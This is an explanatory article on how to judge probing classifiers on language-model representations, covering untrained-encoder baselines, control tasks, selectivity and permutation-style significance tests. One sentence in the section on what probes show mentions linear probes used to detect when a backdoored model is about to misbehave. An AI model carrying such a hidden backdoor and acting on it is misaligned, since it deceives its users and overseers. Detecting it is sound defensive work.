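# How to define and measure probe complexity: untrained-encoder baselines, description length and Pareto probing

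## What a probe is and why its score is ambiguous

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the internal vectors of a neural network, called the encoder, to find out whether those vectors carry some property of the input. Because the probe learns from labelled examples, a high score may be due to the encoder's vectors or to the probe's own learning, and the score alone does not show which. The probe's complexity matters because a more complex probe can learn more of the task itself. Most of the argument about what probe scores mean comes from research on language between 2016 and 2021, when the properties of interest were grammatical ones, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Researchers still use probes on much larger models, and their scores have the same ambiguity.

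### Encoders and their vectors

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) uses the sentence "Soon she was running the office" as an illustration, and most of what follows uses it too. An encoder turns each of the six words into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its first layer computes a new vector for each word from these initial vectors, and each later layer does the same from the output of the layer before it. The researcher runs the sentence through the encoder, picks a layer, and copies out the vector at "running". This vector is the representation of "running" at that layer, usually written $h$. It is frozen, meaning that nothing the researcher does afterwards changes the encoder's weights.

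Three kinds of encoder recur in this literature. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence one word at a time and combines each word with a state carried over from the earlier words, so its vector for "running" in "Soon she was running" also depends on "Soon she was". *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which pairs LSTMs running left to right with LSTMs running right to left. ELMo was trained to predict the next word in each direction on roughly 30 million sentences, and it produces three layers of vectors per word. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model of the same name, a transformer, which is a network in which every position can draw on every other position at once. During training, 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) are hidden, and BERT learns to predict them from the text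 on both sides. The smaller published version has 12 layers, with 768 numbers per vector. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, but the main proposals about probe complexity grew out of experiments on them.

All of these vectors are contextual, so the word "play" gets one vector in a sentence about baseball and a different one in a sentence about Broadway. Peters and colleagues show an example of each whose nearest neighbour is another use of the word in the same sense. A non-contextual vector is the same in every sentence. fastText, a widely used set of trained word vectors, has one vector for each word type, meaning the word as a dictionary entry rather than a single occurrence. A one-hot vector has a position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in its own word's position and 0s elsewhere. Random word vectors are drawn once per word type and then kept fixed. One-hot and random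 vectors encode only the word's identity, which makes them useful for comparison.

### What the probe has to predict

In part-of-speech tagging, the probe sees the vector of one word and predicts its grammatical class. The correct classes for the example are adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, *-ing* form of a verb, determiner and singular noun. The usual source of labels for English is the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus that includes about 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal. It uses 45 tags, such as VBG for the *-ing* form.

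Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) supertagging replaces the 45 part-of-speech tags with 1,327 supertags, each of which records how a word combines with its neighbours. "The" receives NP/N because it takes a noun on its right and forms a noun phrase. Once every word has a supertag, the sentence has only a few possible parses, so the task requires much more knowledge of syntax than part-of-speech tagging does.

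The other two tasks concern dependencies, the grammatical links between each word and the word it depends on. In dependency arc labelling, the probe receives the vectors of two linked words, such as "she" and "running", and predicts the relation between them, which here is subject. In dependency parsing, the probe isn't given the links and must predict which word in the sentence each word depends on.

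### Linear and multi-layer probes

The simplest probe in common use is linear. In the notation of Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, it computes

$$p(t \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh),$$

where $t$ is a tag and $W$ is a matrix with one row per tag. Multiplying $W$ by $h$ gives 45 scores, and the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training adjusts $W$ and leaves everything else alone. (Many versions add a constant for each tag.) With BERT's 768 numbers and 45 tags, $W$ has 34,560 entries.

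A multi-layer probe puts one or more extra steps in between. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the version with one hidden layer as

$$\operatorname{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h)),$$

where $g$ replaces every negative number with zero. A hidden layer of 1,000 units is a common choice, and on BERT vectors it brings the count to 813,000 weights. The extra size matters less than what $g$ makes possible. A linear probe can only add up separate pieces of evidence for a tag. A multi-layer probe can respond to a conjunction, such as this word being "running" while the previous one is "was".

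Researchers report either accuracy on sentences they held back from training or cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over all words, with $p$ the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag. The unit is the bit. Suppose two probes both rank VBG first for "running":

- Probe A gives it probability 0.9, at a cost of $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits.
- Probe B gives it probability 0.4, at a cost of $-\log_2 0.4 \approx 1.32$ bits.

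The two probes have the same accuracy, but Probe B's cross-entropy is almost nine times as high because it gives the correct tag a lower probability. A uniform distribution over all 45 tags would have a cross-entropy of about 5.5 bits.

### From a score to a claim

Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ELMo's vectors to predict Penn Treebank part-of-speech tags. It reached 97.3% accuracy using the first LSTM layer and 96.8% using the second, while taggers that other groups built specifically for the task scored between 97.3% and 97.8%. Because a linear classifier adds little capacity, they call the result a direct test of the representations. The reasoning from such a score to a claim about the encoder goes roughly as follows.

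1. The probe tags 97% of the words correctly in sentences it did not train on.
2. Its only input is the vector, so the vector holds enough information to pick the tag.
3. The probe adds little of its own, and reads off a distinction that the vectors already draw.
4. That distinction is part of speech, rather than some other fact that happens to predict it.
5. The encoder's training put it there.
6. So the encoder has learned to represent part of speech.

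The measurement is sound, and the statement about information follows from it, but the step from that statement to the conclusion rests on assumptions. Papers have also not always made clear which conclusion they wanted to draw. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, found papers treating a good score as evidence of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining the term.

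The assumption that the probe adds little can fail. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves all the information in the sentence, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given plenty of labelled examples. Such a probe is a tagger with an unusual input format, and its 97% accuracy reflects English and the training set. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanies the paper, makes the same point by noting that a network can learn to label a camera's photographs, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise objects. Accuracy alone does not reveal the problem. On ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang got 97.2% from a linear probe and 97.3% from a multi-layer one, and the two probes' accuracies differed substantially only on a task with random labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) still lists this as the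 objection that linear probes invite, that the probe itself may have learned the task.

A probe can score well on part of speech without finding it in the vectors, because most English words nearly always take the same tag. In the example, "running" is the only word whose class is in much doubt (it can also be a noun, or describe water). A probe that recognises the other five can tag them from memory. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the case of a probe that maps the vector for "walk" to "verb" because it has learned that pairing, regardless of the word's role in the sentence. Zhang and Bowman found that giving every word its most frequent tag in the training data yields 89.9% on part of speech and 71.6% on CCG supertags. Against that baseline, only about seven points of a 97% part-of-speech score need further explanation. The lower figure for supertags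 also suggests that supertagging is the more informative of the two tasks, since memorisation accounts for less of the score. With another corpus and tag set, Pimentel and colleagues got 86% for English part of speech and 68% for dependency arc labels by a similar lookup.

We can't safely attribute even the remaining seven points to the encoder. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* describes a toy language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and an encoder that emits only two symbols, M and N. These roughly match the grammar but don't distinguish R from S. If the probe receives only the symbols, its errors show that this distinction is missing. But real vectors nearly always contain the identity of the word as well. The probe can then memorise which words are R and which are S, combine this with the M or N, and score well on a distinction that the encoder never made.

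Training may not be responsible for a probe's high score. An LSTM with random weights still computes its vector at "running" from "running", "was" and the words before them, so different words generally produce different vectors. The vector therefore retains information about the input, and a probe with enough labelled data can learn that the vectors produced by "was running" go with the tag VBG. Zhang and Bowman proposed this explanation after finding that untrained LSTMs scored within a few points of their best trained models on part-of-speech tagging.

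A probe's score also leaves open whether the encoder uses what the probe finds. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, and answering the question takes experiments that alter the vectors and check how the output changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes as evidence that information is present, but not that the model uses it. They also separate a property that is encoded in a representation from one that is merely computable from it, the distinction that makes a probe's score ambiguous. For some purposes neither distinction matters much. For example, the survey describes linear probes that detect when a model with a hidden backdoor is about to misbehave, and these only need to detect the misbehavior. The ambiguity matters when someone wants to draw a conclusion about the encoder.

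### The case for linear probes, and what is wrong with it

The obvious remedy is to use a probe too simple to do much by itself. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the original argument for this, in work on networks that classify images. It starts from the data processing inequality in information theory, which implies that if each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone, no layer can hold more information about the label than the one before it. Each layer instead puts the information in a more convenient form. The paper illustrates the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same kind of data printed as rows of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. A linear classifier is a natural way to measure convenience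 because the network's own last step is a linear classifier.

Another reason to use linear probes is practical. Training one with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a poor score is not the result of an unlucky run. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured.

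A linear probe can still be large. The early layers of another image network, Inception v3, have a few million features each, and a single linear probe on one of them takes up several gigabytes. Alain and Bengio had to reduce the probe's input, partly to save storage and partly because a probe that large could overfit and give a meaningless result.

They partly concede a deeper difficulty. Training pushes the last layer of a classifier towards linear separability, meaning that flat boundaries in the space of vectors can separate the classes. They write that any separability in the lower layers is only a by-product. Their probes also predicted the same classes that the network had learned to predict. A language model's top layer feeds a linear map too, but that map predicts missing or upcoming words, so it gives no reason to expect the current word's part of speech to be linearly readable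 in any layer.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, argue that a linear probe's failure should not count as proof that a property is missing, because most intermediate representations are not trained to make a given property available to a linear map. An early layer might encode a tag in a form suited to the recurrent layer above it, which has the context needed to interpret it and is structured differently from a simple probe. They also object to complex probes, because the probe's own architecture affects the score. They prefer to skip the probe and measure how strongly the language model's vectors correlate with those of a separately trained tagger.

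They also report that probe accuracy stayed nearly flat over 50 epochs (passes through the training data) while the language model kept improving, and conclude that probes are ineffective for tracking what a model learns. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their first measurement came after a full epoch of more than 227 million words, and by their own account part of speech is among the first things a language model learns. The objection about linearity does not depend on this evidence, and seems only to restate what Alain and Bengio had already acknowledged.

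Choosing a probe doesn't resolve the ambiguity by itself. A low score from a linear probe may mean only that the vectors encode the property nonlinearly, and a high score from a flexible probe may come from what the probe itself learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* narrows the claim to something testable: the representation has features that predict the property, and a specified family of functions, trained in a specified way on a specified dataset, can use them to predict it on new examples better than a baseline. Researchers still have to choose the baseline and the family. Belinkov imagines an experiment that produces a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. To answer, researchers have to decide what to compare the score with and how to penalize the probe's complexity.

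## Untrained encoders as a baseline

One baseline for a probe's score is the same probe's score on an untrained encoder, which has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Because the untrained encoder has learned nothing about language, whatever the probe achieves on its vectors must come from the input, the architecture or the probe's own learning. A trained encoder's score is therefore evidence about training only if it is higher than this baseline. Zhang and Bowman ran this comparison on part-of-speech tagging and CCG supertagging, and found that the gap between trained and untrained encoders depends heavily on how much labelled data the probe gets.

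### Zhang and Bowman's experiment

Their main question was which training task teaches an LSTM the most syntax. Encoders in earlier studies had often differed in their training text as well as their task, which made the two causes hard to separate. Zhang and Bowman took all their text from the data of a machine translation conference, kept the LSTMs as alike as they could, and varied the task:

- In language modelling, the network predicts the next word. One version reads only from left to right. A bidirectional version joins the vectors of two separately trained models, one for each direction.
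- In translation, the network turns English into German.
- In skip-thought training, it reads a sentence and generates the one that follows.
- In autoencoding, it reads a sentence and generates the same sentence again.

Zhang and Bowman trained encoders on 1, 5, 15 or 63 million sentences, except that the translation encoders stopped at 5 million because no more sentence pairs were available. Each encoder produced 1,000 numbers per word at each of its two LSTM layers. For the untrained baseline, they set the biases to zero and drew the weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the same range they used to initialise the trained networks. They made two untrained networks, whose best scores differed by about 0.1 points when the probe was trained on all the labelled data.

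The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and was trained on all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labelled sentences. The table gives its accuracy in percent, using the better LSTM layer of each encoder. Both language models were trained on 63 million sentences. The row for random word vectors uses the untrained network's input layer, before the LSTM adds context. The lookup gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

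| Input to the probe | Part of speech, 1% of labels | 10% | 100% | Supertags, 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-tag lookup (no probe) | 81.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 62.3 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| Random word vectors | 79.1 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 59.3 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| Untrained LSTM | 74.5 | 90.5 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 77.0 | 85.4 |
| Left-to-right language model | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 76.2 | 82.3 | 84.9 |
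| Bidirectional language model | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 83.9 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

With all the labels, the untrained LSTM was about 3 points behind the best language model on part of speech and 8 behind on supertags. On both tasks it closed more than half the gap between the lookup and that model. Translation encoders came second among the trained networks, with 96.0% on part of speech and 92.2% on supertags. A bidirectional language model trained on only 1 million sentences beat them, which answered Zhang and Bowman's original question in favour of language modelling.

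Autoencoders did slightly worse than the untrained network, with best scores of 93.1% and 84.5%. After training on 63 million sentences, the second layer of one autoencoder scored only 70.2% on part of speech, far below the lookup. An untrained encoder therefore doesn't set a lower bound on scores, because training on a task that doesn't need syntax can make tags harder to recover.

With 1% of the labels (a few hundred sentences), the untrained LSTM falls below the lookup on both tasks. The bidirectional language model loses only 2 points on part of speech and 9 on supertags, so its lead on part of speech grows from 3 points to 20.

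### What the probe learns from random vectors

Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that the probe memorises which arrangements of words go with which tags. With few training examples, most arrangements in the test sentences are new to the probe, so the information about neighbouring words mixed into each vector only adds noise. This would explain why, with 1% of the labels, the untrained LSTM does worse at part-of-speech tagging than the random word vectors it takes as input.

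To test the explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify, from one word's vector, the word a fixed number of places before or after it. The possible answers were about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus. Probes were more accurate on untrained encoders than on any trained encoder. The trained encoders' advantage in predicting tags therefore can't come from preserving more information about which words are nearby. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained encoders had learned real syntactic features.

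The evidence about the untrained encoders is less direct, because the test shows that a probe can recover neighbouring words from their vectors, but not that the tagging probe does so. Memorisation fits the collapse at 1% very well, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both results.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes Pythia, a family of open language models, at many points during training, including step 0, before training begins. On three groups of number-comparison tasks, the step-0 probes score between 0.86 and 0.89, while probes trained on shuffled labels stay below 0.56. No pair of numbers appeared in both the training and test data, but individual numbers did. A probe could therefore learn a value for each number from its token and compare the values itself. For this reason, the paper does not count these scores as evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

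The baseline also helps test whether differences between layers come from training. Earlier work on translation encoders found that the first layer gives better part-of-speech scores than the second, which suggests that training stores simple grammar in the lower layers. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in the untrained LSTM, with 93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second, so at least part of the pattern must come from the architecture.

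### Why the left-to-right model loses on supertags

After 63 million sentences of training, the left-to-right language model scores 84.9% on supertags, half a point below an untrained LSTM, probably because the untrained LSTM reads in both directions. "Running" takes an object in "she was running the office" but not in "she was running", so its supertag is different in each. A left-to-right model computes its vector for "running" before it reads "the office", so it can only predict whether an object follows. The untrained LSTM's vector also contains information about the later words, transformed by random weights, and a probe trained on enough labels learns to use it.

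The other rows support this reading. The bidirectional language model beats the left-to-right model by 8 points on supertags, even though its vectors are no larger, but by less than 2 on part of speech, which depends less on the words that follow. With a tenth of the labels, the left-to-right model beats the untrained LSTM by 5 points on supertags, so its lower score with all the labels is a poor guide to what it learned. An untrained left-to-right LSTM would have been a fairer baseline, but Zhang and Bowman did not include one.

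Subtracting the untrained encoder's score from the trained encoder's doesn't reliably measure what training contributed, because two probes can tag the same word correctly for different reasons. On part of speech, the difference is 3 points out of 97 with all the labels. But the bidirectional model's probe reaches 94.8% with 1% of the labels, when it has had little chance to memorise arrangements of words. The small gap at full data therefore doesn't show that the trained encoder's probe got its score by memorising too.

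### Other random encoders

Researchers were training simple classifiers on random networks before probing existed. In reservoir computing, they fix a random network, called the reservoir, and train only the part that reads its states. Echo state networks use a recurrent network as the reservoir, and researchers have applied them to speech recognition, language modelling and time series prediction. They build these systems to score well. A probe on an untrained LSTM has the same design, so its success on tagging should perhaps not have been a surprise.

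*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) had already included untrained encoders in a probing study. It probed sentence vectors on ten tasks, with 100,000 training sentences for each. The most successful design was a bidirectional LSTM that keeps, for each position in the vector, the largest value found at any word. Probes on the untrained version identified the tense of the main verb with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the same design trained to translate into German. In detecting whether a word in the sentence had been replaced, the untrained version scored 73.3% and the trained one 73.4%. In identifying which of 1,000 words the sentence contained, the untrained version scored much higher, 88.8% against 56.0%, much as in Zhang and Bowman's test with neighbouring words.

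Conneau and colleagues inferred that the architecture must suit sentences well. One reason they give is that repeated multiplication by a random matrix leaves a trace of each word's position. They admit that this doesn't explain the score on replaced words, because the replacement can be anywhere in the sentence. The score also depends on the encoder's design, so "an untrained encoder" can refer to many different baselines. On the replaced-word task, where guessing gives 50%, an untrained LSTM that keeps only its final state got 51.1%, and an untrained convolutional network got 61.4%.

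*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) extended the comparison to sentence classification more broadly. It ran trained word vectors through random networks and found that well-known trained sentence encoders gained surprisingly little over these random encoders. Wieting and Kiela present random encoders as a more suitable baseline for the field. Some of the random encoders' strength may still come from training, because their input word vectors were trained.

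### Which parts are random

Conneau and colleagues gave their untrained encoders trained fastText word vectors, while Zhang and Bowman randomised everything. Both papers call the result untrained, but only a comparison with Zhang and Bowman's baseline includes the effect of training the word vectors.

| Baseline | Random part | Trained part | What it means if the trained encoder scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
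| Fully untrained encoder, as in Zhang and Bowman | All weights, including the word vectors | None | Training somewhere in the network made the property easier for this probe to learn |
| Random layers over trained word vectors, as in Conneau and colleagues | The layers above the word vectors | The word vectors | The trained layers add something that random layers do not |
| Random word vectors, as in the input layer of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM | One vector per word type | None | The score requires more than the identity of each word |

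Conneau and colleagues got 89.1% on tense by averaging the fastText vectors, with no LSTM. The untrained LSTM's 89.2% therefore doesn't show that a random LSTM is good at encoding tense, because the word vectors already carry that information. Most verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense, so an average over the words is usually enough to identify it.

It also changes what Zhang and Bowman's 20-point gap at 1% of the labels means. The bidirectional language model's word vectors, without context, give 89.7% on part of speech, 15 points above the untrained LSTM. The LSTM layers add only the other 5 points. Trained word vectors probably help because words of the same class have similar vectors, so the probe can tag words that don't appear in its few hundred training sentences. With all the labels, trained and random word vectors score within half a point of each other. The LSTM layers matter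 more for supertags, which depend more on context. With 1% of the labels, the trained word vectors reach 67.5% and the layers above them reach 83.9%. To test whether BERT's upper layers compute syntax, it would be better to randomise only those layers, because a comparison with a fully random BERT also includes the gain from trained word vectors.

Baselines without a random network can also estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the input. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes language models for information about a text's authorship, uses four. Three are classifiers that use only the text, in the form of character sequences, word sequences or 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation. The fourth is a probe on the average of the model's input vectors, before the network has processed them. A probe on the model's internal vectors has to beat these baselines to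 show that the network's processing adds something. The paper also repeats its procedure with shuffled labels to check whether the procedure produces good scores even when there is nothing to find.

### A significance test against random networks

Zhang and Bowman needed only two random networks because the gap they found between trained and random networks was many times larger than the difference between the two random ones. When the gap is smaller or random networks vary more, a researcher needs to know how often a random network would do as well as the trained one by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose a hypothesis test for this. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the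 emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability research has the same weakness, and that a range of methods besides probing also produce plausible findings from random networks.

Their test applies to any method that yields a score. For a probe it works as follows:

1. Train the probe on the trained encoder and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. This can be its accuracy on held-out data.
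2. Choose a way of randomising the encoder, and make $B$ random versions.
3. Train a new probe on each random version in exactly the same way, and record the scores $T^{(1)}_{\text{null}}, \dots, T^{(B)}_{\text{null}}$.
4. Compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the random versions that score at least as well as the trained encoder.

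If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The null hypothesis is that the trained encoder's score arose from random computation. The added 1s count the trained encoder as one more draw from the same pool, and they guarantee that when the null hypothesis is true, $\hat p$ is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. They also keep $\hat p$ from falling below $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100. With Zhang and Bowman's two networks, the limit would be 1/3, however far the trained encoder outscored them.

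Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomisations each. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's vectors over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the reinitialised BERTs. The later layers did show a clear upward trend relative to the reinitialised models.

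In one experiment on part of speech, linear probes trained on the vectors of individual tokens in 500 sentences were most accurate on BERT's middle layers, the only layers that stayed significantly above the random networks. The effect was also much smaller against the random networks than against the usual baseline, a majority-class guess.

The third task was based on a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. $R^2$ was about 0.45 for the word vectors alone and fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than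 the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

That last figure is large because the random networks hardly differ from one another, but the gain in $R^2$ itself is modest. Most of the geography that a linear probe can find in this model is already in the word vectors. The model's layers do seem to add some spatial structure, but a researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited them with nearly all of the geography.

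Méloux and colleagues caution that the part-of-speech result does not mean that BERT's other layers lack information about part of speech. The test measures only what the trained model adds, and much of this information is already available at the input and survives a pass through random layers. A layer can therefore fail the test even if a probe can use it to tag 90% of words correctly. In a fully reinitialised BERT, the word vectors are random too, but they still identify each word, so the probe can learn the word's usual tag.

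They are also modest about a positive result, and call the removal of such artefacts "a very low bar for interpretability." A significant result shows that the trained encoder does better than chance variation among random ones would explain, but not that it uses the property. Their remark that no dead-salmon artefact can remain after full randomisation is too strong, because the guarantee limits how often false findings occur but doesn't rule them out. The guarantee also applies to only one test at a time, and the salmon study was about failing to correct for multiple tests. A researcher who tests BERT's 12 layers separately and applies the standard correction needs a p-value of about 0.004 for each. Reaching that takes at least 239 random networks, so 100 are not enough.

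Full randomisation is only one option. Méloux and colleagues list several others and ask researchers to report which they chose:

- Reinitialising a single block of layers isolates what that block contributes.
- A partly trained checkpoint isolates what the rest of training added.
- Shuffled labels test whether the vectors and the labels are related at all, which is a much weaker claim than that training related them.
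- A random rotation of the vectors tests whether a finding depends on individual neurons. It is of little use for a linear probe, which can undo the rotation in its own weights.

### How much data the comparison needs

A test can also miss a real difference because it has too little power. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated the power of comparisons between two probes by drawing many samples from the test data and counting how often the difference was significant. Their significance test was McNemar's, which uses only the items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong.

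Zhu and colleagues needed far more test data to detect small gaps than large ones. BERT and a version damaged by brief training on scrambled text were roughly 13 points apart at detecting swapped words, and 256 test sentences were enough to distinguish them. BERT and GloVe, a set of non-contextual word vectors, were typically about 3 points apart on tense, for which 1,024 test sentences were too few and 4,096 were enough. A linear probe and a small multi-layer probe on BERT were about 1 point apart on swapped words. Even 16,384 test sentences were not enough to distinguish these two, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that there might be no difference.

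By this standard, the film-review experiment was small. With 1,000 sentences, it could easily have missed a 3-point advantage for trained BERT. Each probe had to fit 769 weights to the 900 sentences in its training portion, so overfitting may also have lowered the trained network's score. The upward trend in the later layers is what one would expect if there were a real difference that the experiment could not confirm. More reinitialisations would not help much, because the scores are noisy for lack of sentences. The experiment is good evidence that comparing BERT with guessing exaggerates what its training contributed, but it does little to show that the training contributed nothing to sentiment.

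Sample size explains the part-of-speech result less well, because Zhang and Bowman's 1% condition used about as many labelled sentences and the trained encoder still led by 20 points. Architecture may explain part of the difference. A transformer passes each word's own vector upwards along with what its layers compute, so random layers in BERT probably preserve more of the word's identity than a random LSTM does. The corpora, tag sets and probes also differed, and neither paper includes an experiment that separates these causes.

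Adding training sentences for the probe shrinks the gap between trained and untrained encoders, because untrained encoders benefit more from the extra data. In Zhang and Bowman's results, a hundredfold increase in the probe's training data cut the gap on part of speech from 20 points to 3. Extra test sentences only reduce the noise. A researcher who enlarges both sets together, as Zhu and colleagues did, may therefore be measuring a smaller gap more precisely. It makes more sense to enlarge only the test set, and to report the gap at several sizes of training set. Codelength, which adds up a probe's errors as its training data grows, combines those sizes into one number, and it separates trained from untrained ELMo more clearly than accuracy does.

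## Control tasks: the same encoder with random labels

An untrained encoder shows how well a probe can do without the encoder's training, but not how much the probe can memorise from the trained encoder's vectors. To measure that, Hewitt and Liang keep the trained encoder and replace the labels. In their control tasks, each word type has a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The encoder can't have learned these labels during training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label.

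### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the construction has four steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type. Hewitt and Liang draw common tags more often, so that the random labels have about the same mix as the real ones.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag its type drew, whatever the context. If "running" draws the determiner tag, it is a determiner both in "she was running" and in "running water".
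4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same frozen vectors with these labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can get most of the labels right if it can identify each word from its vector and has memorized that word's label. Its maximum accuracy is the share of held-out words that occur in the training data, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

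Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on its control task}.$$

Suppose a small probe and a large probe each tag 970 of 1,000 held-out words correctly. On the control task, the small probe gets 700 right and the large one 930, so their selectivities are 27 and 4 points. The large probe can memorise an arbitrary tag for almost every word in its training data, so it could have reached much of its 97% by memorising each word's usual tag. The small probe can memorise fewer, so more of its accuracy probably comes from features that words of the same class share. This evidence is indirect, because control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise, and the probe may have memorised less on the real task.

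### Probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank. Besides part of speech, they tested dependency edges, where the probe picks the word that each word depends on. Sentences differ in length, so the control task can't assign each word type a fixed position. Instead, it randomly assigns each type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. For dependency edges, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words as $h_j^\top A h_i$, where $A$ is a trained matrix.

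The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in points. The default probes have 1,000 units per hidden layer. Dropout here sets a random 40% of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. Hewitt and Liang picked the settings for the last three rows by hand with selectivity in mind.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
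|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
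| Linear or bilinear, hand-picked | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, hand-picked | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, hand-picked | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points and control-task accuracy by nearly 22 points. Even the linear probe memorises many of the random labels. On dependency edges, the default probe with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than the real syntax. Selectivity can't be compared between the two tasks, because remembering one of three rules for a word is easier than remembering one of 45 tags, and real edges are harder to predict than real tags.

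Shrinking the one-hidden-layer tagger from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised selectivity by 12 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1. Training on fewer sentences also helped on part of speech, but it reduced accuracy too much on dependency edges. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked for both tasks at the right strength. Early stopping helped only the multi-layer probes on dependency edges.

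Dropout was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it lowered the selectivity of both multi-layer taggers. Researchers use it to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorising word types helps as much on test sentences as on training sentences, which is probably why dropout doesn't discourage it. Dropout did help the linear and bilinear probes. The bilinear probe was more than twice as selective with dropout as with Hewitt and Liang's hand-picked setting, although they write that their hand-picked settings did better in every case.

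The hand-picked linear tagger also has a bottleneck of 10 numbers, so it has essentially the same number of weights as the hand-picked tagger with one hidden layer. The linear tagger's control accuracy is 64.0% and the other's is 80.6%, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear and ten multi-layer part-of-speech probes. The multi-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Operations" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes built their own distinction by combining separate signs of plurality and of proper nouns, which linear probes are less able to do.

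### ELMo's first two layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained bidirectional LSTM that reads ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Vectors | Linear: part of speech | Control | Selectivity | One hidden layer: part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
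|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
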